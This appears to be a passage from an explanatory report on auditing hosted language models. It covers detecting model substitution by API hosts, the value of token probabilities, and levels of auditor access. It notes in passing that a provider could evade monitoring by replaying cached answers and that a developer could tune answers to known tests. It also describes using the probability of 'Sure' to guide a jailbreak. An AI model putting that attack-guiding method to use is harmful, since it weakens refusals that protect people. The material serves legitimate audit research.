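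An honest host might also use an unusual temperature or system prompt, which would raise or lower the scores of all its replies. So the method first finds the temperature at which the scores average about zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. It flags the endpoint if there are more of these than honest settings tend to produce.

With 200 requests per audit, costing less than $0.16, the method wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9 per cent of the time. When 10 per cent of replies came from a substitute, it detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. In one set-up, the substitute was the previous version of the advertised model, served by the developer at its default settings, and the method caught it only 7 per cent of the time even when it supplied 25 per cent of replies.

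Under the same rules, an adapted version of Model Equality Testing never detected the 10 per cent substitution. Gao and colleagues hadn't designed it for that task, and the rules set a high threshold to avoid flagging honest hosts with unusual settings. *API-TAIL* also has the advantage of using token probabilities, but these come from the auditor's own copy of the model, so the method can't audit Claude or GPT-6.

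Another proposal, *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), checks a model's identity from the reasoning summaries that some services display. This suits closed services better, since outsiders often can't control the prompts or sampling settings there. But the provider writes or filters the summaries, so they are a less direct record of the model than its token probabilities.

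Any method can fail if the provider recognises the test. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider could store old answers to the monitoring prompt and keep returning them after the model changes. An evaluator can make this harder by varying the prompts, at some extra cost. Providers may also decline to answer questions. When the researchers asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two wouldn't share details.

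### Research with missing models

When researchers in the studies described so far couldn't get a model's probabilities, they tested other models or counted ten sampled answers, as Farquhar's and Tian's teams did. Counting so few answers can make a result less precise, as it did in Tian's comparison of stated confidence with the models' own probabilities.

Radvand and colleagues' sampling method is more exact but needs about 100 times as many draws. It succeeded in most of their settings, which is encouraging for researchers who study a few short texts but much less so for anyone who wants to score a whole benchmark.

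Other methods leave out models that don't return log-probabilities. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues reached 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, and only 164 (23 per cent) returned log-probabilities. Those included all the xAI models then available and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series. xAI's newer models do not return them, so coverage of leading models has probably shrunk.

Open weights don't always let evaluators verify a hosted model. The two Amazon Bedrock endpoints where the near-tie test failed both served gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family. Anyone with the hardware can run gpt-oss and read every probability, but those probabilities wouldn't show whether Bedrock was serving the same model.

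The larger effect is on research, where much of the evidence on calibration, forks, rare behaviours and reasoning comes from open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Researchers use these models partly because they cost less to run and because some methods need a model's activations or weights, so restoring log-probabilities to commercial APIs wouldn't remove the whole imbalance. But it would let researchers check cheaply whether results about calibration hold for the models most people use.

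### How much access do auditors need?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need far more than text. They distinguish four kinds of access:

- With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and see outputs.
- Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as token probabilities or some activations.
- White-box access covers the weights, activations and gradients, and lets the auditor fine-tune the model.
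- Outside-the-box access covers documents, training data, code and the developer's own test results.

They give three reasons not to rely on text. A model can receive too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Auditors also can't study the model separately from the filters around it, which is the problem with OpenAI's classifiers. And a developer that knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

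Token probabilities play a small part in this argument. In the paper's table of techniques, they let black-box auditors do only one more thing, which is guide an attack. For example, an auditor might reword a harmful request and see the probability of "Sure" as the first word rise from 0.0001 to 0.0003. The auditor would then know that the rewording had helped and could build on it, whereas the refusals alone would not reveal the improvement because the model would still refuse nearly every time.

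The table gives this as a common example, not a complete list. It leaves out testing for contamination, measuring the probabilities of rare words and detecting model changes, so grey-box access is more useful than the table suggests. Still, Casper and colleagues have a point about priorities, because an auditor who could fine-tune a model might uncover a dangerous ability that its normal token probabilities don't reveal.

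In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) put more weight on the drawbacks of access. Companies want to protect trade secrets, wider access creates security and privacy risks, and auditors have limited money and expertise. Cen and Alur conclude that auditors should have at least black-box access. An auditor can run the same text-based test on very different systems and repeat it after an update, and the results are evidence about the system itself rather than about how its developer built it.

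The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur say that black-box access isn't always enough and name log-probabilities as one possible addition. They propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the parties first agree on the claim to test and the acceptable error rates, then work out what evidence the test needs.

A claim about rare outputs can justify asking for token probabilities. If a developer claims that a forbidden word appears in fewer than one in a million replies to a prompt, an auditor who sees only text needs about 3 million replies without the word to support the claim at 95 per cent confidence. If the auditor also has the word's probability at each position, a far smaller sample could be enough. For a claim that a model refuses at least 95 per cent of harmful requests, ordinary sampling is enough, and the auditor has little reason to ask for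 probabilities.

Developers can protect confidential information by controlling auditors' access rather than refusing it. Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal safeguards, including secure research environments and interfaces through which auditors can run their own analyses without being able to copy the model. Such safeguards seem easy to apply to token probabilities. To check a benchmark for contamination, a developer could run the auditor's script on its own machines and release one total log-probability for each ordering of the questions. The auditor would get the p-value without seeing any single token's probability, though someone would have to verify that the developer had run the script on the right model.

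Audit rules don't guarantee outside evaluators access to token probabilities. Cen and Alur summarise seven laws, directives and proposals that call for audits or assessments, including the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act and New York City's law on automated hiring. Their summaries cover who carries out an audit, how often and what it must assess, but none includes a right to token probabilities. The full legal texts may be more specific, but Casper and colleagues also found that calls for audits often don't specify the form of access. Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose the access they had. For a result such as "no harmful replies in 1,000 attempts", that would mean stating whether the auditor saw only text, which sampling settings applied and whether the provider's filters were on.
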